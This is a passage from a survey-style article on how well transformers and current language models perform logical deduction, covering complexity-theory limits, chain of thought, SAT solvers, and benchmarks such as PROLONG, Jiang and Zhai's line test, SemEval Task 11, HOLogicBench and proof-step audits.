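where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, one for every combination of a start, a midpoint and an end.

| Statements in the chain | Lines on paper | Layers with doubling | Blank tokens with doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 24 | 512 |
| 128 | 127 | 32 | 2.1 million |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 38 | 1.1 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 58 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

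Merrill and Sabharwal point out that 32 layers, as in some small language models, are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers, as in a larger one, for 2.1 billion. But this method would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens for 2.1 billion points, so the network would run out of working space long before it ran out of layers. The network must also receive the links as a complete table of which points connect, not as English sentences.

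Doubling breaks down when rules have several conditions. Suppose grade 3 requires grade 2 and a clean record, and grade 4 requires grade 3 and a letter from an employer. The combined rule from grade 2 to grade 4 must include both the record and the letter. After a few more rounds, a combined rule can have many conditions, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. A better method might exist, but because the problem is P-complete, it would imply that every problem in P is also in NC.

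Trained transformers also gain more from depth than from width. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track the arrangement of five objects through a series of shuffles, and measured the longest series on which each network was at least 95% accurate. Their fitted curves imply that a network with 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers can follow about 23 shuffles. Doubling the length of the vectors raises this to about 30, while doubling the number of layers raises it to about 55, and using 24 layers raises it to about 310. However, shuffles form a single chain, so this experiment tests the easier kind of problem, where doubling works.

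### What changes when the transformer writes out its steps

When a language model writes a chain of thought, each token becomes part of the input for the next one and goes through all the layers again, so the number of sequential steps is no longer limited by the number of layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. The transformer writes the output of one gate at a time and looks up earlier outputs when it needs them.

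For Horn rules, the steps can be the lines of an ordinary derivation. To write the next line, the transformer has to find a rule whose conditions are all already in the text, and it can check all the rules at once. Forward chaining never has to derive the same statement twice, so there are at most as many lines as there are statements. The example with the grades takes *n* − 1 lines and no blank tokens.

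A few written steps are not enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta report what different amounts of writing allow, assuming that the number of digits grows with log *n*:

- With about log *n* tokens, a transformer still can't solve anything outside TC⁰.
- With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P.
- With no limit, it can carry out any computation that any computer can.

The second result is for a simplified form of attention that averages over only the highest-scoring tokens. Extra layers do more than the same number of extra tokens, because about log *n* layers are enough to follow a chain of links. But if the number of layers grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*, a transformer can only solve problems in NC, while with a polynomial number of extra tokens it can solve any problem in P.

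Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) show in *Let Me Think!* that a model can't always save time by replacing one long chain of thought with a vote among many short ones written in parallel. In their problem there are two separate paths, and the model has to decide which of two end points is on the same path as the starting point. A single chain of thought of polynomial length solves it, but a majority vote among polynomially many chains of some constant length is hardly better than guessing on large problems. The proof assumes that some problems that need very little memory are outside TC⁰.

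They also analyzed a simplified model in which each written step looks up the neighbors of one point. If the paths have length *L*, then *L* − 1 lookups always give the right answer, while (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer give exactly 50% accuracy. With that few lookups, the model can't connect the start to either end, and because the points are named at random, the unexplored part of the graph is equally likely to connect the start to each end. Real transformers can look more than one link ahead in a single pass, so the exact threshold does not apply to them. But experiments with branching paths showed a similar pattern. When Mirtaheri and colleagues slightly shortened the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available reasoning model, it needed many more chains to compensate.

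### Solvers also run out of time

A well-written forward-chaining program solves a Horn problem in time roughly proportional to the length of the input, so even large problems are manageable. Statements such as "Smith or Jones is at work" make the problem harder because they require reasoning by cases. With these, the question becomes propositional satisfiability, which is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

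The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) illustrates such problems with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all possible groups. Whether a fast way exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. First-order logic is harder still, because no procedure can decide every case, however long it runs.

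Most modern satisfiability solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses whether some statement is true, works out the consequences, and continues guessing until it finds an assignment that satisfies every sentence or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it derives a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible, and backs up. The input entails each new clause, so if the solver reports that the sentences can't all be true, that is correct, barring a bug in the program. If it runs out of time on a hard problem, it reports that it has no answer. A transformer that answers in one pass always gives an answer, and nothing in its design ensures that the answer follows from the input.

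Writing out steps doesn't make hard problems easy either. With a polynomial number of tokens, a transformer can only solve problems in P, so it can't solve every satisfiability problem unless P equals NP. With unlimited tokens, it could imitate a solver step by step, but it would need at least as many steps. Solvers and transformers therefore have the same limits on the hardest problems, and the solver's advantage is that its conclusions are entailed by its premises.

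Such limits may not matter much in practice, as a recent result about satisfiability illustrates. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed for the hardest satisfiability problems grows exponentially. The model's algorithm beats exponential time on large enough inputs. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility if there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm will never beat CDCL. CDCL still takes exponential time on some inputs, but engineers routinely use it on problems with hundreds of thousands of variables because the problems they care about are seldom the hardest ones.

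The refutation does not settle P versus NP, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still slower than polynomial. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when AI models proved a related conjecture in November.

### Whether training finds the right weights

Results about transformers also concern the worst case and inputs of unlimited length, whereas a real language model can read only a limited number of tokens. The results also depend on how researchers model the network. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits and receive no information about the positions of tokens. Even if such a network writes out intermediate tokens, it can decide whether to accept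 a text only from how often each token occurs, counted up to some maximum. So it can't distinguish "Every teacher is a member" from "Every member is a teacher". The transformers of Li and colleagues calculate with a fixed number of digits too, but they receive positions, and their vectors get slightly longer as the input grows. They can solve every problem in P if they write out a polynomial number of tokens.

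Most importantly, training may not find the weights that a proof describes, as happened with BERT on SimpleLogic. Kolaitis and Sengupta say a central challenge for the field is to relate such proofs to how trained models behave.

Some experimental evidence is encouraging. Li and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks, including computing the output of a circuit, which is P-complete like the Horn-rule problem. Shallow networks learned the tasks when the training data included the intermediate steps. On the tasks that seem to require many steps in sequence, networks that had to answer directly needed many more layers or failed. Mirtaheri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on connected paths and found that its chains of thought gradually became longer. The problems in both studies were artificial.

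Proofs about training are much rarer, because they have to follow how the weights change. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a single-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce errors. The task is to follow a chain of assignments. Given that *a* is −1, *b* is the same as *a*, and *c* is the opposite of *b*, the network writes that *b* is −1 and then that *c* is +1. The paper proves that training on short chains teaches the network to solve them step by step. Under the usual assumptions, the harder versions of the task are outside TC⁰, so no fixed-depth transformer could solve them at every length without writing out intermediate steps.

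Whether a network trained on short chains can solve longer ones depends on the operations in the chain. Some operations work like turns of a dial with six positions, where only one turn leads from any given position to any other. With these, the network can solve much longer chains than those in training. Other operations are shuffles, and many different shuffles move an object from the first place to the second. This makes it harder for the network to focus its attention on the assignment it needs next, and it can solve chains only a constant factor longer than those in training.

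Huang and colleagues also proved that the network can get past this limit by training on its own solutions. Each round of training doubles the length of the chains it can solve, up to the maximum length in their setting. Experiments with small transformers agreed with both results. But the task is much simpler than applying rules in general, because exactly one operation comes next at every point. The network never has to choose between rules or notice that one of a rule's conditions is missing.

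## Testing current language models on depth, wording and content

A transformer that writes out enough steps can in principle apply Horn rules at any depth. Large general-purpose models now routinely write out steps without special training on the rules. To test how well this works, researchers change one property of a problem, such as its depth or wording, and keep the kind of inference the same.

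### Deep proofs and long texts

PROLONG, the benchmark in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, has 2,400 questions about Prolog programs. A typical rule is

p(*X*, *Y*) :- q(*Y*, *X*), s(*X*)

which means that p holds between *X* and *Y* if q holds between *Y* and *X*, and s holds of *X*. The symbols have no other meaning, so general knowledge is no help. Half of the questions are provable. In the other half, the generator has altered one fact that the proof needs. The programs contain no negation or loops, and there is only one rule for each conclusion, so a model never has to choose between rules. But most rules have several conditions, and many of these need a rule of their own, so the programs grow quickly. The table shows median sizes, along with the time a Prolog interpreter took on the provable questions.

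| Depth | Rules | Facts | Input tokens | Prolog, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 | 0.34 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 | 0.42 |

A proof of depth 22 therefore has 22 rules on its longest branch but roughly 2,400 altogether.

The researchers tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All were nearly perfect on shallow questions, but beyond depth 10 most approached 50% accuracy, the score for guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to depth 12, dropped sharply between 14 and 16, and was close to guessing at 22. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16, but it fell to 67% at depth 20. Most models increasingly answered "unprovable" as the programs grew. The Qwen3.5 models instead ran out of tokens before answering, sometimes as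 early as depth 10.

Four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, although the limit was 64,000. For the largest programs, that is about eight tokens per rule, hardly enough to write down each rule's conclusion. These models can't have written out complete derivations, and complexity theory gives little reason to expect correct answers without them. The researchers acknowledge that a higher limit might have raised the scores, but most of the models did not reach the existing one.

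#### Depth or length?

In these programs, deeper proofs also mean longer texts, so either could be the cause. The researchers wrote 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked questions of different depths about each one, so a question of depth 2 came with the same long program as a question of depth 10. The table shows the average accuracy of four openly available models.

| Depth of question | Accuracy, program only as long as the proof needs | Accuracy, same long program for every depth |
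|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

Depth and program length both affect accuracy. Accuracy drops 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10 when length is held constant. At depth 0, where the model only has to look up a fact, accuracy is almost 14 points lower with the longer program. The longer programs also contain material irrelevant to the shallow questions, so distraction may explain part of the apparent effect of length.

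Depth is much less of a problem when the total number of rules stays small. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, generated 2,880 problems with depths of 5 to 20. A proof of depth 20 in QMFOL uses 20 rules, compared with about 1,800 in PROLONG. A language model put the rules into English sentences about food, animals, universities or mathematics. To catch mistranslations, the researchers had the sentences translated back into logic and kept a problem only if a theorem prover still gave the intended answer (true, false or unknown).

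Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.0% of these problems right and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort got 97.4%, and neither did noticeably worse on the deepest ones. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% and called 88% of the false conclusions unknown, much as the models in PROLONG defaulted to "unprovable". Adding 20 irrelevant rules to a problem lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy at high effort by less than two points, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 85.9% to 76.6% and the older Qwen3-32B's from 76.7% to 50.4%.

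#### Right answers for the wrong reason

To see how GPT-5.5 reached its answers at depth 22, the PROLONG researchers examined OpenAI's summaries of its reasoning. When GPT-5.5 wrongly called a question unprovable, it typically began the proof correctly and then stated that a necessary fact was missing, although the program contained it.

GPT-5.5 also gave 84 correct "unprovable" answers. Only 34 of the summaries named the missing fact. Another 21 cited as missing something the program could prove, 15 were vague or incomplete, and 14 gave an answer without reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning is public, did worse. It called 97 of the 100 provable questions unprovable and named the missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers. Its accuracy on unprovable questions therefore came mostly from answering "unprovable" to nearly every question.

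A summary can leave out a fact that the model found, so the figure of 34 may be too low. GPT-5.5 itself classified the explanations, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its classifications by hand. DeepSeek's one-sided answers support the same conclusion without relying on a judge.

PROLONG tests chaining, and it uses Prolog instead of English to avoid ambiguous sentences and interference from what a model already knows. Its scores therefore don't measure how the same models would do with 2,400 rules in prose. The models also had no tools, whereas a model with a Prolog interpreter could have run the program and had the answer in half a second. Companies have since released stronger models, so the 67% at depth 20 reflects what models could do in the spring of 2026.

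### The same problem in different words

If a model works from the meaning of the premises, rewording them without changing the meaning should not change its answer. Jiang and Zhai based what they call competence-based evaluation on this idea. They choose a rule, generate problems of any size that the rule applies to, and count a problem as solved only if the model answers every equivalent version correctly, rather than averaging scores over a fixed set of questions.

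The main test uses people standing in a line. The premises compare neighbors and come in random order. For example, Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Cal, and Cal is in front of Dan. The question is whether Amy is in front of Dan. The second version reverses some of the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and reorders them all.

Six models took the test with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. GPT-4.1 scored 98.5% on the original wording with 4 people and 77.5% with 1,024. On the reworded version with 1,024 people, it scored 68.5%, and it got both versions right in 56.8% of pairs. If its results on the two versions were independent, it would get both right 53% of the time, so at this size GPT-4.1's success on one version only weakly predicts its success on the other.

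Some of this is randomness, because a model can give different answers to the same text. But when Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-4.1 the same prompt twice, its answers agreed 96.4% of the time, averaged over all sizes. When they turned every sentence around and reshuffled the order, agreement fell to 79.7%. Reshuffling alone barely changed its accuracy, so the model's difficulty was mainly with "behind".

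Word choice also affected accuracy. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose by five points with the same change. It also did well with an invented comparison, "more zorbic than". But with the invented directions "vorpward" and "morpward", its accuracy on the reworded version was 54.6%, even though the prompt explained that they were opposites.

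#### What reasoning first changes

Letting the model reason first removed most of these failures. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 the same problems at four levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4 to 1,024 people | Reworded, 4 to 1,024 people | Original, 2,048 people | Reworded, 2,048 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
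| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect up to 1,024 people. With 2,048, it scored 94% on the original wording but only 65% on the reworded version. Size alone doesn't explain the 65% score, because Jiang and Zhai also changed the rewording at 2,048. Up to 1,024 people, the reversed sentences all came from one end of the line, while at 2,048 they were scattered along it at random. The original wording stayed the same throughout, so the drop to 94% is a fairer measure of the effect of size. The remaining 29 points are due to wording, and scattered reversals might have lowered scores on shorter lines as well.

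#### A shortcut in the test

The line problems can be solved without the long chain of inferences they seem to require. Every question is about the two people at the ends, and each of them occurs in only one premise. A model can find the sentence "Amy is in front of Bob", infer that Amy is at the front because no other sentence mentions her, and answer "yes". With 1,024 people, it only has to check that the other 1,022 comparisons don't mention Amy.

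Jiang and Zhai concede this. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the model put the whole line in order, and a wrong one could mean that it failed to find or understand one sentence, not that it reasoned badly. But the shortcut makes the wrong answers more surprising, because the model had to do less to avoid them.

An earlier version of the test contained an even simpler clue, because the list of everybody's names at the start of each prompt was in the order of the line. Qwen3.5-27B, with no training on these problems, scored 90.5% with the ordered lists and 77.3% after Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names. Models can evidently pick up statistical shortcuts from within a prompt as well as from training data.

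A smaller experiment used Horn rules, for which no such shortcut is known. The rules joined made-up words, and the two phrasings put each rule's conditions either before or after its conclusion. Most of the eight models did well with four rules. With 32, all of them scored within four points of guessing when the conditions came first. These models also answered without writing out steps first. Theory predicts that models answering Horn-rule problems this way will fail once there are enough rules, and 32 is a small number.

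### What failure on a large problem says about soundness

A single answer that doesn't follow from the premises shows that a procedure is unsound. GPT-4.1 got a few of the four-person lines wrong, so a test with thousands of rules isn't necessary to show that a language model lacks the guarantee of soundness that a resolution prover has by construction.

A model could fail with thousands of rules even if its individual inferences were good. Suppose it applied each rule correctly 99.9% of the time, and a single error ruined the whole proof. It would complete 91% of proofs with 95 rules, the median at depth 10 in PROLONG, but only 9% of those with 2,400. Such errors would also produce the observed bias, because a proof in PROLONG needs every rule, and a model that overlooks one will conclude that the question is unprovable. But the short outputs suggest that the models often didn't attempt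 the whole proof.

Failing to find a proof that exists is a failure of completeness. Solvers also fail this way when they run out of time, but they can report it, as QA3 did with "no proof found". A model that has lost track of its search through a program of 2,400 rules is justified only in giving a similar answer. GPT-5.5 could not give one as its final answer because PROLONG's prompt allowed only "provable" and "not provable". But the prompt did not require GPT-5.5 to say that a fact was missing when the program contained it. For anyone relying on the explanation, that false statement about the premises is worse than an abandoned search.

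Good scores at moderate sizes don't establish soundness, because no finite set of problems covers every rule, wording and subject. They are evidence of reliability on problems like those in the test, which is what people need to know for many purposes, provided their own problems are similar.

### Believable conclusions

People are influenced by whether a conclusion sounds true when they judge whether it follows from its premises, even though this has no bearing on its logical validity. The psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave people pairs of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. The table shows how often they accepted the conclusion.

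| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People paid some attention to the logic, since they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

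In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found that the language models of the time, like people, reasoned more accurately when the content supported the logical answer. But on the Wason task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule, the largest models did much better than people and made different mistakes.

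Task 11 of SemEval 2026, part of an annual series of competitions in language processing, tests whether systems can judge an argument's validity while ignoring its plausibility. The arguments are syllogisms, which have two premises about how categories overlap. In one of them, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because the premises allow for a canine that is neither a fish nor a mammal.

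The organizers measure the content effect by averaging the differences in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments of equal validity, and between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. A system that goes only by logic would score zero. The people tested in 1983, whose results are in the table above, score 47 points. For example, they were right about 89% of the believable valid arguments and 56% of the unbelievable valid ones, a difference of 33 points.

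The leaderboard in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) shows at least nine teams with 100% accuracy and a content effect of zero in English. This is weak evidence about language models, because only 24 forms of syllogism are valid and a program can look them up. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. It uses text patterns and a language model to identify the form, and a table to decide whether the form is valid, so the language model never has to judge the argument.

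Systems that left more of the judgment to language models did slightly less well. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small model on syllogisms with abstract placeholders instead of real things and reached 96.3% accuracy. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, combined the votes of five language-model classifiers and sent disputed cases to a solver. They reached 94.3% accuracy, with a content effect of 2.85.

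*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports limited accuracy and a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B when it is used on its own, but this model is far smaller than the leading ones. The paper also notes that the test set is small and the ranking formula very sensitive, so a few chance errors can lower an accurate system's rank by many places. The competition therefore doesn't show how strong the content effect is in the best models.

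A model can also add a fact about the world to a proof as an extra premise. One of Zheng and colleagues' problems includes the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and asks whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number (a number one less than a power of 2, such as 7). The premises neither imply this nor rule it out. DeepSeek-V3.2 added the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd, combined it with the false premise that all natural numbers are even, and answered "true". Using what one knows is usually sensible in everyday life, but the instructions here were to use only the premises.

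#### Words with a new meaning

A text can also define a familiar word in an unfamiliar way, as contracts and technical manuals often do. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, wrote 30 short problems about logic and circuits, some of which redefine a standard term. In Boolean algebra, *AB* normally means "*A* and *B*", *A* + *B* means "*A* or *B*", and *A*′ means "not *A*". One problem defines *AB* as *A* + *B* and asks for the simplest form of *AB* + *A*′*B*. Under the usual meaning, the answer is *B*. Under the new one, the expression becomes

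(*A* + *B*) + (*A*′ + *B*)

which is always true, since either *A* or *A*′ must be. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered *B*. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the definition here but not in another problem, where the text described a "NAND" gate that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. That is how an AND gate behaves, and Claude insisted on the standard NAND.

The three models got 80% to 90% of the problems right, so each made only three to six mistakes, too few to estimate how often this happens. Some of the problems also have no agreed answer. For example, if a text contradicts the usual meaning of "NAND", it could contain a new definition or an error, and a careful engineer might well ask which was intended.

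### Rules about rules, and harder puzzles

In most tests of deduction, the rules are fixed and the task is to infer what follows about particular people or things. In practice, people often have to work out which rules apply. A library might have separate rules for residents and visitors, a temporary rule that overrides both during an exhibition, and a requirement that loans to other libraries satisfy both libraries' rules. This kind of reasoning, which logicians call higher-order, treats whole policies as things one can select, combine or modify.

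*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,379 such cases, based on simplified criminal law, invented regulations and a Chinese university's rules for reimbursing expenses. The proof assistant Isabelle verified the answers. Average accuracy across 16 model configurations was 53.9%, and the best, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 66.0%. The models included small versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 but none of the leading closed models, so the results don't measure the state of the art.

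Cases that involved selecting or combining policies were the hardest, with averages of about 44%, compared with 79% for cases about one policy overriding another. Wu and colleagues point out that the reasoning depth was similar in both groups. But the harder cases used about 25 rules each and the easier ones about seven, so the type of reasoning may not be the main reason for the gap.

A more informative experiment changed one fact at a time in 250 of the cases, where some changes should reverse the answer and others should not affect it. Even when the three models in this experiment had answered the original case correctly, they failed to adjust to a decisive change 13% to 24% of the time. When the change was irrelevant, they switched their answer or gave none in 23% to 34% of cases. No model got more than 48% of the cases right in all three versions. RuleTaker had shown a similar weakness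 in the deletion test. A separate review of 80 correct answers found reasoning errors in 12.

*HyperLogic* (2026) tests stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on logic problems in Chinese. It first shows how poorly older benchmarks now distinguish between models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, and 97.5% on SATBench, which turns satisfiability problems into stories. On DivLogicEval it scored 80.5%, compared with 32% for GPT-3.5. Its 85% on FOLIO is harder to interpret, because an audit found errors in 42.5% of that dataset's formal translations, and correcting the answers changed models' scores by 11 to 23 points.

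For the new problems, students wrote short situations and AI agents made them more complicated without working out the answers. Two other agents then separately translated each finished problem into logic, and solvers computed the answers. On the easier set, GPT-5.6 Sol got 77.6% of the problems right and Claude Opus 5 74.2%, while the other five models scored between 44.6% and 57.9%. Each problem has about five questions and counts as right only if the model answers all of them correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92.6% of the individual questions correctly. On the harder set, which has far more possibilities to consider, no model exceeded 16%, although Claude Opus 5 reached 56% when it could write and run code.

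Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors on the easier set were mistakes in listing the cases that the premises allow. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol missed a possible case two to four times as often as it included an impossible one. GPT-5.6 Sol made the two mistakes about equally often.

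## Whether the steps behind a correct answer are valid

When only answers are scored, a model can overlook a possible case and still be marked correct, as long as that case doesn't change the answer. The review of correct answers in HOLogicBench revealed reasoning errors, but someone had to read the reasoning to find them.

Saparov and He checked steps systematically in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2023). Their PrOntoQA problems use invented words. From "Every wumpus is a tumpus" and "Alex is a wumpus", a model should conclude that Alex is a tumpus. The sentences are so regular that a program could translate each step of a model's chain of thought into logic and check it. This let Saparov and He distinguish invalid steps from valid steps that don't help answer the question. If every wumpus is also a lorpus, "Alex is a lorpus" is a valid step, but it doesn't help with a question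 about what tumpuses are like. The GPT-3 models of the time mostly took valid steps. They had trouble choosing among several valid ones, because after choosing an unhelpful step they did not systematically go back and try the others.

### Checking each step with a prover

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate freer text into first-order logic. They gave ten models 1,083 problems from ProofWriter, FOLIO and a harder version of PrOntoQA. GPT-4o translated the premises and every sentence of a model's reasoning, and the theorem prover Vampire then tested whether the premises entail each sentence, contradict it or leave it open. In a second test, Vampire tried to derive the right answer from the entailed sentences alone.

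One problem was about a character called Sally. The right answer was "true", and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, gave it. In logic, its reasoning looks like this:

1. dumpus(Sally)
2. gorpus(Sally)
3. gorpus(*x*) → zumpus(*x*)
4. zumpus(Sally)
5. zumpus(*x*) → romrus(*x*)
6. romrus(Sally)

This looks like a good proof. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, and line 6 from lines 4 and 5. But the model made up line 2. Vampire can derive neither gorpus(Sally) nor its negation from the premises, so the argument has nothing to stand on. (In PROLONG, GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and reported facts as missing that were in the program.)

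A model can also give steps that are all true but prove a different statement from the one it was asked about. Asked about the statement that Fiona is not big, GPT-3.5 argued that Anne is big, and its answer happened to be right. Some wrong answers came from stranger errors. GPT-4o correctly derived that Bob is white but then gave the wrong verdict on that statement, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the same rule 20 times.

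On the PrOntoQA problems, more than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained only steps that followed from the premises, and enough of them to support the answer. General models such as Llama-3.1-8B got a similar share of the answers right, but their steps often did not form a proof. On ProofWriter, even the reasoning models sometimes gave correct answers that their steps did not support.

The audit makes mistakes, mostly in translation. In one FOLIO problem about a pet dog called Leo, DeepSeek-R1's response included the step that a pet dog is a type of pet. GPT-4o translated this as "all dogs are pets", which the premises don't support, so the audit marked a harmless step as unsupported. For 32% of the FOLIO responses, the audit could not produce a usable translation. It still did much better than language models asked to judge the steps. The audit averaged between 84 and 94 out of 100 against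 human labels on the three datasets, on a measure that gives equal weight to the verdicts "true", "false" and "unknown". GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 38 and 61 as judges, often because they rejected correct steps that left something implicit.

The audit can detect unsupported claims but not missing steps, because it compares each sentence with the original premises and not with the sentences the model wrote before it. If a model answered the question about Rosa by writing only "Rosa may borrow maps", the answer would pass both tests, because the premises entail it.

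Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested individual inferences in *LogicTrack*. For each step, the model has to list the premises and background assumptions it uses, and a solver checks whether these entail the conclusion. The table shows how often each of five of the seven models answered correctly, and what share of its steps failed the check.

| Model | PrOntoQA, correct answers | PrOntoQA, unverified steps | ProofWriter, correct answers | ProofWriter, unverified steps |
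|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.0 | 64.3 | 88.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 100.0 | 11.2 | 100.0 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 | 15.1 | 54.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.0 | 25.4 | 80.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0 | 34.2 | 59.8 | 40.8 |

A step counts as unverified if the translation into logic fails or the solver can't decide, so the 64% of Gemini's steps that were unverified on PrOntoQA may include valid ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered a set of science questions without writing any steps, and the paper's table lists 100% of its steps as unverified. More than half of Gemini's steps failed the check on each of the eight benchmarks, including some where its answers were the best of any model. The cause looks more like a writing style that the translator handles badly than poor logic. When Hu and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the steps that failed, the unverified share on FOLIO fell from 76%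 to 28% while the share of correct answers went from 79% to 78%, so whatever was wrong with those steps had made little difference to the answers.

### Proofs that need no translation

The benchmark in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* avoids the translation problem by having models write their proofs in a formal language small enough to describe in a short prompt. An ordinary program checks the proofs. The problems use abstract symbols, so general knowledge doesn't help.

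On a basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 wrote correct proofs for 35% of the problems, DeepSeek 3.1 for 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 94%. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, although OpenAI had reported 99.5% for o4-mini on the AIME, a mathematics competition that requires only final answers. Newer models do much better on several of the basic tasks, but no model solves the hardest ones.

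The checker ignores small slips in notation and reports the first real error, so researchers can assess a proof's plan separately from its execution. Leading models often had a good plan but got individual steps wrong. Saparov and He had found almost the opposite in GPT-3. Models have probably become better at planning, but the two tests also require different steps. PrOntoQA mostly requires one simple pattern of inference, while a formal proof requires many small steps of different kinds, including introducing and discharging assumptions correctly.

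Models also rejected inferences from their own proofs when given the same inferences in isolation. A theorem prover can't be inconsistent in this way, because it applies the same rules whatever else is in the proof. The inconsistency makes it hard to say whether a model has mastered a rule, but it also means that the model could catch some of its own errors by checking a proof one step at a time.

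### A good argument may not be how the model got the answer

All these audits assess a text, but they can't show that the network used that text to reach its answer, because models can also solve short problems without writing anything down. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four openly available models on small problems in propositional logic. In one, A is true, B is false and C stands for "not A or not B", and the question is whether C is true. The models had to give the truth value as the next token.

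Qwen3-8B got 87% of the problems right. Each problem had a twin in which one changed fact reversed the answer, and Qwen3-8B got both right in 75% of the pairs, compared with 25% for independent guessing. It must therefore have worked out most of these answers internally. If someone then asked it for an explanation, it could write a flawless derivation of an answer it had reached in some other way, or a faulty derivation of an answer it had computed soundly.

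These problems take only one or two steps, and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B scored just 64% and 65%. For long derivations, complexity theory gives good reason to think that the written steps help produce the answer, since a fixed number of layers can't apply Horn rules to arbitrary depth. But the PrOntoQA and ProofWriter problems in Zheng, Li and colleagues' audit take only four or five steps, far fewer than the dozens of layers in a large model. To find out how a model gets its answers on problems of this size, researchers have to examine the network's internal computations and alter them.

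### Backward chaining in a small transformer

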